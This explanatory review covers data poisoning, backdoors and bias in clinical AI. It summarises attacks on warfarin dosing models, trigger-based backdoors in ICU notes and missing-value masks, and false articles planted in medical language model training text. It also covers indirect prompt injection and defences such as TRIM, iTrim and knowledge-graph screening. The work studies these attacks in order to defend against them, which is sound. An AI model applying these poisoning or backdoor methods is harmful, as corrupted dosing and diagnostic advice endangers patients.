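# Poisoned or biased training data in clinical AI: how confident recommendations go wrong and how clinicians and hospitals detect it

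## How a clinical AI learns to recommend a treatment, and what its confidence means

Clinical decision support software advises doctors, nurses and pharmacists on questions about individual patients, such as how likely a complication is, which drug to start and how much to give. Older programs apply rules written by experts. Newer ones use machine learning, in which a program adjusts many internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits a set of examples, called training data. It then applies the fitted pattern to new patients. In medicine, the examples are mostly records of past care and writing about medicine. Errors in them can make the advice wrong even when the software works as its makers intended.

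In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds or alters training data to make the model err in a way they want. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, applies the term whenever an adversary controls part of the training data. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a phrase in a note or a mark on a scan. Dataset bias, which needs no attacker, is a systematic gap between the training data and the patients or facts they should represent. For example, if a hospital under-treated some group of patients for years, a model trained on its records will tend to repeat the under-treatment.

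Researchers have poisoned medical models in experiments and found biased ones in use. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes eight attacks on working hospital systems, but labels them all as hypothetical.

### Three kinds of system

The simplest kind of clinical AI predicts a number from a patient's data, such as a risk, a blood level or a dose. A well-known example is for warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose depends partly on the patient's genes. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009) fitted a dosing algorithm to clinical and genetic data from 4,043 patients. The review *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* covered 14 studies from 2022 to 2025. Eleven were retrospective, meaning they used existing records, and only three reported any safety outcomes.

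A second kind learns a treatment policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state a patient may be in. It uses reinforcement learning to search for the sequence of actions that produces the highest total reward, as defined by its designers. Because the program isn't allowed to experiment on patients, it usually learns from a fixed archive of past decisions and their outcomes.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, did this with 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital. Loop diuretics rid the body of excess fluid, and doctors disagree about when to start and stop them. The team cut each stay into windows, most of them 24 hours long, described each window by 243 numbers, and grouped the windows into 60 patient states. Each day had two possible actions, diuretic or no diuretic. The reward was zero until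 the end of the stay, then +100 if the patient went home alive and −100 if the patient died. The resulting policy left the decision to clinicians in 36 states, agreed with what most of them did in 22, and diverged clearly in two. In those two, the team estimated that mortality would have fallen from 3.8% to 2.2%. This estimate comes from a simulation on old records, and no patient was treated on the policy's advice. *ABC'S of AI*, a clinician's guide to such studies, takes as its example a policy for timing vasopressin in septic shock, with data on more than 14,000 patients. The drop in deaths projected for that policy also comes from a simulation on old records, not from treating patients on its advice.

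Language models, the third kind, answer in prose. Developers first train such a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. They tune it on sample answers, then use reinforcement learning to tune it further on people's comparisons of competing answers. Some products add retrieval, in which the software searches a store of documents, such as a hospital's guidelines, and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question.

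### One dose, from the records to the screen

Tacrolimus keeps the immune system from attacking a transplanted organ. Too little risks rejection and too much is toxic, so hospitals measure the level in the blood and adjust the dose. *AI-Driven Tacrolimus Dosing in Transplant Care* (Huo, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, built at UC San Diego Health, that predicts the next morning's level and derives a dose from it. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the data, but the paper is detailed enough to show where tampering or skew could get in.

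A clinical AI learns from the data that staff enter. Someone charts each dose and its time, and the laboratory files each blood level. A person can enter false data without breaking into the system. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation personnel, data analysts and research coordinators among those whose ordinary jobs give them access to data collection.

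The San Diego team then narrowed its data from 1,597 patients to the 1,262 who had a single type of transplant and consistent records, including levels on two consecutive mornings. This excluded patients whom the wards measured less regularly. If those patients differ from the rest, the model has no examples of the difference.

The team then cleaned the data. The laboratory reports any level under 2 ng/mL as "<2", which the team replaced with 1. Where a value was missing, the team carried the patient's last one forward, or used the median of all patients if there was no earlier value. For drugs that interact with tacrolimus, the model received a yes or no for use in the previous three days, but not the dose. Some such choices are unavoidable, but once the gaps are filled, a guessed value looks like a measured one. A faulty or malicious cleaning script can also change thousands of records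 that nurses charted correctly.

For another task, sorting patients into underdosed, on target and overdosed, the team also copied the rare extreme cases, so that each record with a level below 5 or above 13 ng/mL appeared four times in the training data. A falsified level of 14 ng/mL would also have appeared four times.

During training, the model processes each patient's days in order, with 62 variables per day. The fitting procedure reduces the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and recorded levels. A miss of 4 ng/mL therefore adds sixteen times as much to the error as a miss of 1 ng/mL. The formula is the same whether or not the recorded levels are correct.

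The team shuffled the values of each variable in turn and measured how much the predictions worsened, to see which variables the model relied on. This is a post hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the model's output. Recent levels, recent doses, type of organ and interacting drugs ranked near the top, as a pharmacist would expect. The number of recorded meals also ranked near the top. Huo and colleagues suggest that nutrition affects how the body absorbs the drug, which is plausible. Meal counts might also reflect which patients were recovering, or how carefully a ward kept its charts. In the last case, the meal count would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. The shuffling test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

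The team tested the model on the same hospital's patients from 2024. Its predictions were off by 1.88 ng/mL on average, but by 4.37 ng/mL when the true reading was above the target window. For a kidney recipient in the first three months, that window is only 3 ng/mL wide, from 10 to 13. A recording error that persisted from the training years into 2024 would also be in the test data, so the test could not detect it.

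Finally, the software compares doses in steps of 0.5 mg, discards any that would bring the daily total above one and a half times the previous day's, and recommends the dose whose predicted level is closest to the middle of the window. The cap limits how much one bad prediction can raise the dose in a day, but a repeated error can raise it further the next day.

The diuretic policy also has weak points. Changing a single outcome from "discharged alive" to "died" moves the reward by 200 points. Lee and colleagues assumed that decisions in each window were based on the patient's state in the previous window. If a doctor was reacting to something that happened in the same window, the data pair the decision with the wrong condition. Their method steers the policy away from actions that clinicians rarely took, which is a sensible guard against guesswork but also ties the policy to the habits in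 the records, good or bad.

Language models take in material from far more people. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy a lapsed or available domain on the list and replace its contents. Sample answers and human comparisons come from many contributors, any of whom could be dishonest. A hospital may also start from a model that a third party has already altered. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the embedding stage, in which software converts text into lists of numbers, to these points of vulnerability.

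### Bad training data, false text and invention

Some false information enters only when the system is in use. A sound model can recommend the wrong tacrolimus dose if someone mistypes a blood level, or if the target range, which comes from the hospital's protocol rather than from training, is wrong. Language models usually receive false information through documents. If the retrieval store contains a guideline with a wrong dose, the model may repeat it. An attacker can also hide commands in a web page or an imported clinical note, a technique called indirect prompt injection. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it may follow the planted text as if the developer had written it.

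The difference matters most for repair. NIST describes retrieval as a way to change what a model can draw on without retraining it. A false document therefore takes effect at once, and its influence on new answers should end when someone removes it. False training data change the model's parameters, so deleting the original record has no effect until someone retrains or otherwise corrects the model. In experiments, backdoors in language models have survived further safety training. A backdoor attack involves both training and use, since the attacker has to corrupt the training data and also get the trigger into a later input. Goh and colleagues warn that staff can mistake a defect from training for an attack during use.

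Language models also make things up when their training data are clean. They are trained to produce likely continuations of text, and a likely continuation can be a dose that appears in no source. A wrong dose looks the same whether it came from a falsified training record, came from a false guideline or was made up by the model, so it is hard to tell the cause from one wrong answer.

### What a stated probability measures

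A predictive system's confidence is the probability it attaches to its output. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match observed frequencies in a given dataset. If a model is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the patients it gives a 70% risk go on to have the event. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* explains that a model can always rank the sicker patient above the healthier one and still be poorly calibrated, giving misleading probabilities for both.

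A model's confidence is based on the data it was given, even when those data are wrong. Suppose a model has 100 records of patients who match the one in front of the doctor, and 90 of them show that drug A helped. Someone falsified 40 of those 90 to show a benefit for patients the drug didn't help. The drug actually helped 50 of the 100 patients, but the model has only the records, so it reports 90%.

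The model has fitted its training data correctly. If it outputs a probability *p*, its total squared error over the 100 records is 90(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0.9. Developers then check the model on held-out records, which they set aside before training. These come from the same source and contain the same share of falsified charts, so the drug is again recorded as having helped in 90 of every 100. The model's prediction of 90% matches that rate, so it is perfectly calibrated on these records.

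A model that gave the true figure would fail this check. The table compares the two and gives the average squared error per patient (lower is better).

| Model's output | Error against the held-out charts | Error against what happened to the patients |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A developer who picks the model with the better test score will therefore pick the wrong one. More data from the same source would not help. With 10,000 such records, the answer would still be 90%, and the statistical margin around it would shrink from about six percentage points to about half a point. The 40 false entries could also arise without any intent to deceive, if a clinic routinely marked patients as improved when they failed to come back.

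The example assumes that the falsified charts are spread evenly between the training and held-out records, as they tend to be when one archive is split at random. If they were only in the training records, the held-out records would show 50%, and the 40-point gap would be hard to miss. A split by date, like the one in the tacrolimus study, may expose a falsification that began or ended between the two periods, and outcomes from an independent source are more likely to expose one. Measures of certainty for treatment policies have the same limit. Lee and colleagues report an effective sample size, which indicates how much of the archive bears on the estimate for a policy, but it does not discount records for being false.

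### Why assured prose is a weaker signal

A conventional classifier outputs a probability for each possible answer. A language model also computes a probability for each possible next token, but the reader normally sees only the text. The model's "confidence" could therefore mean the hidden token probability, a number the model gives when asked how sure it is, or the tone of the answer.

The hidden token probability is usually the best of these measures of confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared it with stated confidence on 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. All the models tended to be overconfident, but the token probability had a smaller squared error than stated confidence for each of them. The difference was slight for GPT-4o,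 the best of the group (0.09 against 0.10). The token probability still comes from the training text, though, so the 90-of-100 problem applies to it equally.

How closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy varies with the model and the medical specialty. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 specialties and asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 100. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy (90.4%) but fifth in calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate (88.6%) but the best calibrated, with an average gap of 6 percentage points. Across specialties, the gap ranged from about 4 points for skin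 disease to 14 for social and preventive medicine. Underconfidence can produce a gap as well as overconfidence, so a 10-point gap does not support Boie and colleagues' conclusion that at least one recommendation in ten is confidently wrong. More convincingly, they caution that a self-reported score is not a standardised internal measure and that models may use the scale differently.

A model's confidence score sometimes seems to have little to do with the evidence. For *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, a study of breast cancer slides, researchers masked the image and asked the questions anyway. Accuracy fell to about 50%, close to chance, but the mean confidence score was still 67.6 and was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a test of models that explain radiology findings to patients, 88.4% of the answers with the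 worst accuracy score came with high stated confidence.

Even if a model's confidence score is inaccurate, someone can compare it with the results of a few hundred answers and correct it. A confident tone provides no number to compare. A language model learns fluent, professional phrasing from the text it imitates, and it can apply that phrasing to a false dose as easily as to a correct one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and stop looking for contrary evidence, makes a doctor more likely to accept the false dose. The sentence "the recommended dose is 5 mg twice daily" shows only how doses are usually written, so a doctor who reads it still has to check whether the dose is right.

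## Deliberate poisoning of dosing and diagnostic models

The evidence on deliberate poisoning of dosing and diagnostic models comes from laboratory experiments in which no patient received a dose from a poisoned model. Researchers added false records to archived patient data, trained a model on the combined set and measured the damage.

The most detailed dosing experiments concern warfarin. Too much causes bleeding, too little allows clots to form, and the safe range between them is narrow. Doctors monitor the drug's effect with the INR, a blood test that reflects how long the blood takes to clot. For most patients, the INR should be between 2 and 3. The dose needed to achieve this varies widely. In the data described below, an untampered model predicted 15.5 mg a week for patients at the 10th percentile and 52.5 mg for those at the 90th. Genes and other medicines account for part of the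 difference, so a prediction based on the patient's data can bring the starting dose closer to the right one.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) poisoned such a model in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. Their dataset covered 5,700 patients and included demographic details, the reason for treatment, variants of two genes and other drugs taken. They kept patients whose INR was in range and used 1,400 records, split equally between training, validation and testing. The models were linear regressions, which multiply each variable by a weight and sum the results. The team reported dose changes for two common versions, ridge and LASSO, which penalise large weights to make the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample.

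### The attack as two nested problems

The attacker in this experiment adds invented patients to the training data. Choosing them is hard because the model doesn't exist yet. Each false record shifts the weights, and the damage done by the next one depends on where the weights have moved. Jagielski and colleagues therefore wrote the attack as one optimisation inside another:

Choose *P* to maximise *W*(*θ*ₚ), where *θ*ₚ is the *θ* that minimises *L*(*T* ∪ *P*, *θ*).

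Here *T* is the set of true training records, *P* is the set of false ones, and *θ* is the model's weights. *L* is the learner's loss, mostly the average squared error, and *W* is the model's error on clean data. The inner problem is ordinary training, which the developer carries out in good faith on whatever records are present. The outer problem is the attacker's choice of false records. A computer can solve both problems approximately by training the model with a trial set of false records, calculating how small changes to them would affect the error, and adjusting them. The experiment limited the number of false records and kept every value within the range of the real data, so a check for impossible values would not have caught any of them.

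The team tested poisoning rates from 4% to 20% of the training data. With about 467 real training records, 20% is roughly a hundred invented patients. The table shows how far the recommended doses moved from the clean model's.

| Share of patients | Change in dose of at least (ridge) | Change in dose of at least (LASSO) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
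| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

The paper lists these figures as quantiles, although its text describes some of them as averages. A dose can't fall by more than 100%, so any larger change must be an increase. The poisoned model would therefore have recommended more than twice the clean model's dose for at least half of the patients. An increase of 139% would raise a weekly dose of 30 mg to about 72 mg. At a poisoning rate of 8%, or about 40 invented patients, the dose still changed by at least 75% for half of the patients.

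These results rest on the strong assumption that the attacker knows the training data and the learning method. The team also tested false patients built from a substitute dataset and added to the real one. On the warfarin data, the resulting error was 1.09 times as large with LASSO, and 1.3 times as large with ridge, as when the false patients were built from the real training data. An attacker with similar records from elsewhere may therefore not need the originals.

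The attack is also crude because Jagielski and colleagues aimed to spoil predictions for everyone, leaving attacks on chosen patients to later work. A pharmacist would probably notice a program that doubled the warfarin dose for half its patients, and a test on clean records would expose it before that. The experiment shows how few false records can change a linear dosing model's predictions, but it provides much less evidence about whether an attacker could do this unnoticed.

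### TRIM, and when it fails

The same paper proposes a defence called TRIM. It relies on the fact that false records which do a lot of damage usually lie far from the pattern in the true ones. The distance between a recorded dose and the model's prediction is called the residual. TRIM works as follows:

1. Estimate how many records are true, choose that many at random and fit a model to them.
2. Calculate the residual of every record, including those left out.
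3. Keep the same number of records as before, this time those with the smallest residuals.
4. Refit the model to these, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Suppose five similar patients need 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 mg a week, and someone adds a false sixth record of 90 mg. The model is the average of the records it is fitted to. TRIM has to keep five records, and its first random choice includes the 90 and omits the 28, which gives an average of 42.4 mg. The false record is 47.6 mg from this average, and no true record is more than 14.4 mg from it. TRIM therefore drops the 90 and refits the model to the other five, which gives 30 mg, the average of the true records.

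In the experiments, TRIM brought the error back to within 1% of the unpoisoned model's and took about 0.02 seconds on the warfarin data. Older methods for handling outliers were unreliable against the same attack, and in some cases did worse than no defence.

TRIM's serious practical weakness is that the user must supply the number of false records. If the example had two records of 90 mg and the user allowed for only one, TRIM would keep the other and settle on 40 mg. If the user allows for too many, TRIM discards real patients' records, starting with those that fit the pattern worst. In a warfarin dataset, these could include people with unusual genes, for whom a good prediction matters most.

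TRIM also needs more true records than false ones, and even then its mathematical guarantee is limited. Let *α* be the number of false records divided by the number of true ones. For ordinary linear regression, the best possible trimmed model has an average error of at most 1/(1 − *α*) times the clean model's error, but only on some subset that contains a fraction 1 − *α* of the true records. With one false record for every five true ones, the error could be up to 1.25 times the clean model's on four-fifths of the true records, and the guarantee doesn't cover the remaining fifth. The procedure may also stop at a solution that isn't the best possible one, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

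TRIM can fail even when most records are true, if the false ones agree with some of the true ones. In the earlier example of drug A, 90 of 100 matching records showed a benefit, 40 of them falsely, and the true rate was 50%. Suppose the developer knows that 40 records are false and runs TRIM. The first fit gives about 90%, which is much closer to the records that show a benefit than to the ten that show none. TRIM keeps the 60 closest records, all of which show a benefit, and discards the rest, including the ten that correctly show none. The second fit gives 100%, which is further from the true rate than the first.

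### A single contributor's share

Twenty per cent is a large share of a dataset for one person to falsify. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) used a more realistic rate, adding 2% of false records to the international warfarin dataset. That dataset had 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of it on average. The attacker knew nothing about the model and had only a smaller substitute dataset.

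Müller and colleagues trained seven kinds of model. Poisoning raised the median error, averaged over patients, from 8.49 to 11.07 mg a week, an increase of about 29% for most of the models. The number of patients with an acceptable dose, defined as within 20% of their true dose, fell by about a fifth. This is a much smaller effect than a doubled dose, but it is also harder to notice. Warfarin models are imprecise even with clean data, so a developer with no clean version to compare might assume that an error of 11 mg a week was the best the data allowed.

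One of the seven models, Huber regression, hardly changed, with its error rising from 8.40 to 8.46. It penalises large residuals in proportion to their size, whereas the usual method squares them, so a few extreme records affect it less. But Jagielski and colleagues had found Huber regression unreliable against their own attack, which used more false records and chose them by optimisation. A model that resists one attack therefore may not resist another.

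Müller and colleagues also showed how much TRIM depends on the poisoning rate it is given. They poisoned three datasets, including the warfarin one, at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0% to 10%. The error on new patients was lowest when the assumed rate was right and rose when it was too low or too high.

Their remedy, iTrim, runs TRIM at a series of assumed poisoning rates and compares the training error on the records kept each time. The error drops steeply while TRIM is still removing false records, then levels off once only true ones remain. iTrim picks the rate at which the error levels off. With 2% of the warfarin data poisoned, it brought the median error back to 8.51, almost exactly the error without poisoning.

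iTrim depends on a visible bend in the curve. The false doses in this experiment were far from the true ones, which made the bend sharp. If a clinic had recorded every dose 10% too high, no small group of records would stand out and iTrim would probably remove nothing. Müller and colleagues tested the defence on 26 datasets, but against an attack they had designed themselves.

### Backdoors in hospital records and scans

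A backdoored model is harder to catch, because its results on ordinary test records can look sound.

Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLM*, built poisoned models that predicted death in hospital from clinical notes taken in the first 48 hours of intensive care. They used MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records, with 14,068 hospital visits for training and 3,107 for testing. In some training notes, they inserted a short, meaningless string of letters and reversed the recorded outcome, so that a patient who had died counted as a survivor, or vice versa.

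They also changed the training procedure by adding a term to the loss that pushed some attention heads to concentrate on the trigger. Attention heads are the parts of this type of language model that determine how much each word counts when the model interprets the others. A nurse or clerk who can falsify notes can't change the training procedure, so the experiment better represents a tampered model from an outside supplier than a hospital where only the records have been altered.

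The trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer in 88% to 91% of cases across four models, while performance on ordinary notes barely changed. Lyu and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. For ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, the AUC was 0.79 with and without the backdoor. With the backdoor, two other models lost 0.01, and the fourth rose from 0.83 to 0.86. A hospital that judged these models by their AUC on ordinary notes would have found no reason to reject them.

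The 90% success rate may overstate the trigger's effect, though. About 88% of the test patients survived, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 88% of the time. The backdoored versions of ClinicalBERT were hardly better, with an accuracy of about 89% on ordinary notes. Such a model may miss many deaths without a trigger, and each miss would look like a success for an attacker who wants dying patients classed as safe. The opposite attack, which makes survivors look likely to die, also worked in 90% of cases. That result is more convincing evidence that the trigger works, because a model that leans towards survival seldom makes that mistake without one.

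*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that needs no control over the training procedure. The researchers worked with tables of 17 clinical measurements over 48 hours, also from MIMIC-III. On average, 57% of the cells in such tables are empty, since staff in an emergency can't record everything. Software fills the gaps with estimates and often gives the model a second table, called a mask, to help it distinguish measured values from estimates. Joe and colleagues used a particular pattern of gaps in the mask as the trigger, and made it resemble the gaps in ordinary records.

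Poisoning 2% of the training records made the models much worse at identifying dying patients when the trigger was present. The team measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most of the deaths with few false alarms. The score fell by up to 0.45 on records with the trigger and by about 0.01 on ordinary ones. For the simplest of the four models, poisoning 0.4% of the records was enough for the trigger to work 98% of the time. An inspector who looked only for implausible blood pressures would miss this attack, because the trigger consists of measurements that staff appear not to have taken.

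Lyu's doctoral thesis, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), presents attacks as well as methods for detecting backdoored language models. One detection method, AttenTD, looks for words that draw an abnormal share of a model's attention. The analysis behind it uses film, restaurant and product reviews, so its value for clinical notes is uncertain.

The trigger on a scan could be a small visual pattern that makes the model report a healthy lung. The evidence for such attacks in medicine is weaker than the literature sometimes suggests. Abtahi and colleagues write that earlier work has poisoned medical imaging models with small numbers of samples, and cite two studies. One is BadNets, a general study of backdoors in image recognition. The other examined whether models can recognise a patient's race from medical images, not whether they can be poisoned.

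### Whether 100 to 500 samples are enough

The same review claims more broadly that an attacker needs only 100 to 500 poisoned samples to compromise a health care AI system, however large the dataset. Its abstract presents this number as the finding of multiple empirical studies. If this is right, a hospital gains no protection from pooling its data with others.

Most of those studies are not about medicine. The five main references in the review's table of attack success rates are all general machine learning research: one on tuning language models with sample instructions, one on poisoned human feedback, two on backdoors in neural networks and one on reinforcement learning agents. The table still labels its rows with medical uses. In the row labeled "Clinical documentation and diagnosis", for example, the study conditions column describes standard language datasets. For imaging, the table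 mentions "some medical imaging datasets" without naming them, and a footnote points to ten further references in a supplement.

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* reports successful attacks on BioGPT, a biomedical language model, after tuning it on breast cancer notes. Along with the experiments of Lyu and Joe, this is good evidence that poisoning can work on medical data. The direct evidence that an attack needs a nearly constant number of false records, even as the dataset grows, comes from general language models. Testing this on medical data would require keeping the number of false records fixed while adding clean ones, but Jagielski, Müller, Joe and their colleagues all reported poisoning as a percentage.

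The claim is likely to hold for some attacks and fail for others. Abtahi and colleagues argue that if a model goes through its training data three to five times, 250 poisoned samples give it 750 to 1,250 exposures in total, however much clean data there is. This argument is plausible for a backdoor. If the trigger never occurs in real records, none of them contradict what the model learned from the poisoned samples, and adding more real records may not weaken the effect.

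Without a trigger, the true records contradict the false ones. Suppose a model predicts the average dose for a group of similar patients, and 100 false records each overstate the dose by 60 mg. In a dataset of 1,000 records, they raise the average by 6 mg. In a dataset of a million, they raise it by 0.006 mg, which nobody would notice. In the warfarin results, the median change in dose also rose from 75% to 139% as the share of false records rose from 8% to 20%. A large dataset therefore protects against crude falsification but may offer little protection against a backdoor.

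The review's hypothetical attacks include a radiology model that misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients, a language model that favours particular drugs, and manipulated records for allocating organs and ventilators. In the most elaborate one, 200 to 500 people book appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms, at a total cost of $20,000 to $200,000. The opening example of 250 altered images that hide early lung cancers is also hypothetical. Abtahi and colleagues rated their confidence in the eight main scenarios as medium for five and low for three. None received a "high" rating, which required direct support from studies relevant to health care. The estimates that detection would take six to twelve months, or years, are also their own judgement.

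### Who could alter the data, and whether anyone has

According to the review, the people who could poison the data include the staff who enter and label it in their ordinary work. Müller and colleagues suggest motives including a personal grudge, a wish to damage a competitor and a bet on a company's share price. Building the model in-house doesn't remove this risk, because the hospital's own staff still supply the records and the developers usually start from outside software or a pretrained model.

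Suppliers have wider reach because a company that sells a dataset or a pretrained model can pass the same fault to every customer. The BadCLM experiment showed that whoever trains the model can also shape the backdoor directly. Joe and colleagues add public datasets and rented computing services to the possible sources. False data could also come from patients' own devices. Jagielski and colleagues describe treatment models that learn from measurements sent in by many participants, where someone who controls a few devices could submit false readings.

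Hospitals that cannot share records sometimes use federated training. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a coordinator, who combines them. A dishonest site can falsify its records or alter the parameter changes before sending them. The coordinator can reject changes that look unlike the others, but an attacker can keep the altered ones within the normal range. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 sites, one of which has 250 false samples among its 20,000. The false samples make up 0.025% of the combined data but 1.25% of that site's own, so an honest data manager at the site has a much better chance of finding them than the coordinator.

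None of these works reports a confirmed case of someone maliciously poisoning a clinical AI system in use. Abtahi and colleagues offer the SolarWinds attack as their precedent. The attackers compromised a software company's product and reached thousands of its customers, but they altered program code, not training data. Müller and colleagues write that data poisoning has already occurred in real life, but the two works they cite are research papers, one on malware detectors and one on image classifiers.

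This is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, because Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 research studies, not hospital incident reports. A falsified chart can also look exactly like a mistaken one, and privacy rules make it harder to tell the two apart by comparing records across patients and hospitals.

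## Poisoning of medical language models and the texts they consult

An attacker may need only a website to poison a medical language model, because much of what the model learns comes from text published by strangers. Falsifying a warfarin dataset, by contrast, requires access to patient records. The evidence again comes mostly from experiments, in which researchers trained or tuned models on false medical text or planted it in sources the models retrieve from. No patient was treated on the basis of the models' answers.

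### False articles in The Pile

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text used to train language models. They first identified which parts an outsider could tamper with if someone assembled the collection again today. According to the paper's supplement, these include Common Crawl (an archive of web pages), GitHub, discussion forums and user-made subtitles. The team classed PubMed, the US index of medical research, and Wikipedia as stable, although it concedes that a false Wikipedia edit made just before someone copies the site could get through.

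Most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed, but Common Crawl also supplies a significant share. The names of specific drugs are among the rarest medical terms counted. This is a concern for treatment advice, because there are fewer true statements about a rarely mentioned drug to offset a false one.

The team had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write false articles averaging 600 tokens in the style of medical research. The model's safeguards did not prevent this. Generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the team produced 150,000 within 24 hours.

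The team first trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens. One was trained on clean text. For six others, false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. The subjects were general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These rates are high. If each model drew on 50,000 false articles, its training text must have repeated each one about five or ten times. The team then trained models of 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, with a smaller share of false articles. The smallest share that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%, in an experiment on vaccines.

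To measure harm, the team gave each model a few opening words, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment" or "risks", and had it continue the text. People read hundreds of these passages, from both clean and poisoned models, and judged whether they could harm a patient. This is a reasonable test of what a model has absorbed, but it is quite different from a doctor asking a commercial chatbot a question. None of the models had been through the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

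The poisoned models matched the clean ones on the usual benchmarks. The medical benchmarks included 1,273 questions in the style of the US licensing examination, 4,183 from Indian entrance examinations and 500 about research abstracts. Such tests draw questions from all of medicine, so errors on a handful of subjects lower a model's score only slightly. The models' small size may also have helped to hide the damage, because models of this size often score little better than guessing on examination questions, which leaves little room for their scores to fall.

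### What the 4.8% refers to

For the vaccine experiment, Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which cost a few dollars at the price above. It led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", according to the paper as quoted by Futurism.

That wording could mean a relative rise of 4.8% or a rise of 4.8 percentage points. If, for example, 20% of the clean model's passages were harmful, the relative rise would bring the figure to about 21%, which would hardly matter in practice, while the percentage-point rise would bring it to 24.8%.

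Given the size of the experiment, the 4.8% increase is almost certainly in percentage points. The team reported that the increase was statistically significant after people had read hundreds of passages. If 20% of the clean model's passages were harmful, a rise of 4.8 percentage points would become significant (in a one-sided test at the usual 5% level) with about 400 passages from each model. A relative rise of 4.8% would need more than 9,000 from each, and still more than 2,000 if the base rate were 50%. The two readings are close only if most of the clean model's passages were already harmful.

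So the poisoned model probably produced about five more harmful passages in every hundred than the clean one. That increase is small for someone reading a single answer, but large for a million tokens of text to have caused. A model that is wrong a fifth of the time even when clean is unfit to advise anyone.

### Whether planted text reaches a training set

Alber and colleagues put their articles directly into the training batches. A real attacker would have to publish the articles, wait for a crawler to copy them and get them past the developer's filters. These filters remove duplicates, spam and low-quality text, and they might remove 2,000 articles from one new website.

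Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) addressed this gap in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They point out that earlier work focused on well-known sources such as Wikipedia and ignored how poisoned text interacts with a developer's filtering. They studied attacks through public discussion pages, where anyone can add text to someone else's website. They measured whether the planted content remained after crawling and curation, and they conclude that the attack is feasible. An attacker who uses such pages doesn't need to own a domain or wait for one to lapse.

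There is also an observed case from outside medicine. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, counted articles in the web archive Common Crawl from Pravda, a network of websites that publishes Russian propaganda. There were 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 in English alone a year later. DFRLab writes that this will "almost certainly" skew the answers of future models. The count does not support that much certainty, because most developers filter Common Crawl heavily before training on it. It does show that a publisher with an agenda can get tens of thousands of pages into the archive within a year, twenty times the number of articles in the vaccine experiment.

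Reading everything before training is no remedy. Goh and colleagues consider screening by medical experts impractical and prohibitively expensive at this scale.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues therefore proposed to check what the model writes. Their screen compares each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts stored as links between concepts. It works as follows:

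1. GPT-4 breaks the answer into triplets, each made of a concept, a relationship and a second concept. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" becomes *aspirin / does not treat / hemorrhagic stroke*.
2. A second program converts each part into a list of numbers and finds the closest entries in the graph. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the program ignores the approximate ones.
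3. The program checks whether the graph contains the matched triplet.
4. If the original claim was a denial, the program reverses the verdict. The graph has no link saying that aspirin may treat hemorrhagic stroke, so the denial counts as true.
5. The screen flags any claim that remains unsupported, and with it the passage that contains the claim.

The graph, called BIOS, had 416,302 triplets linking 21,706 concepts after the team removed synonyms. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 85.7%.

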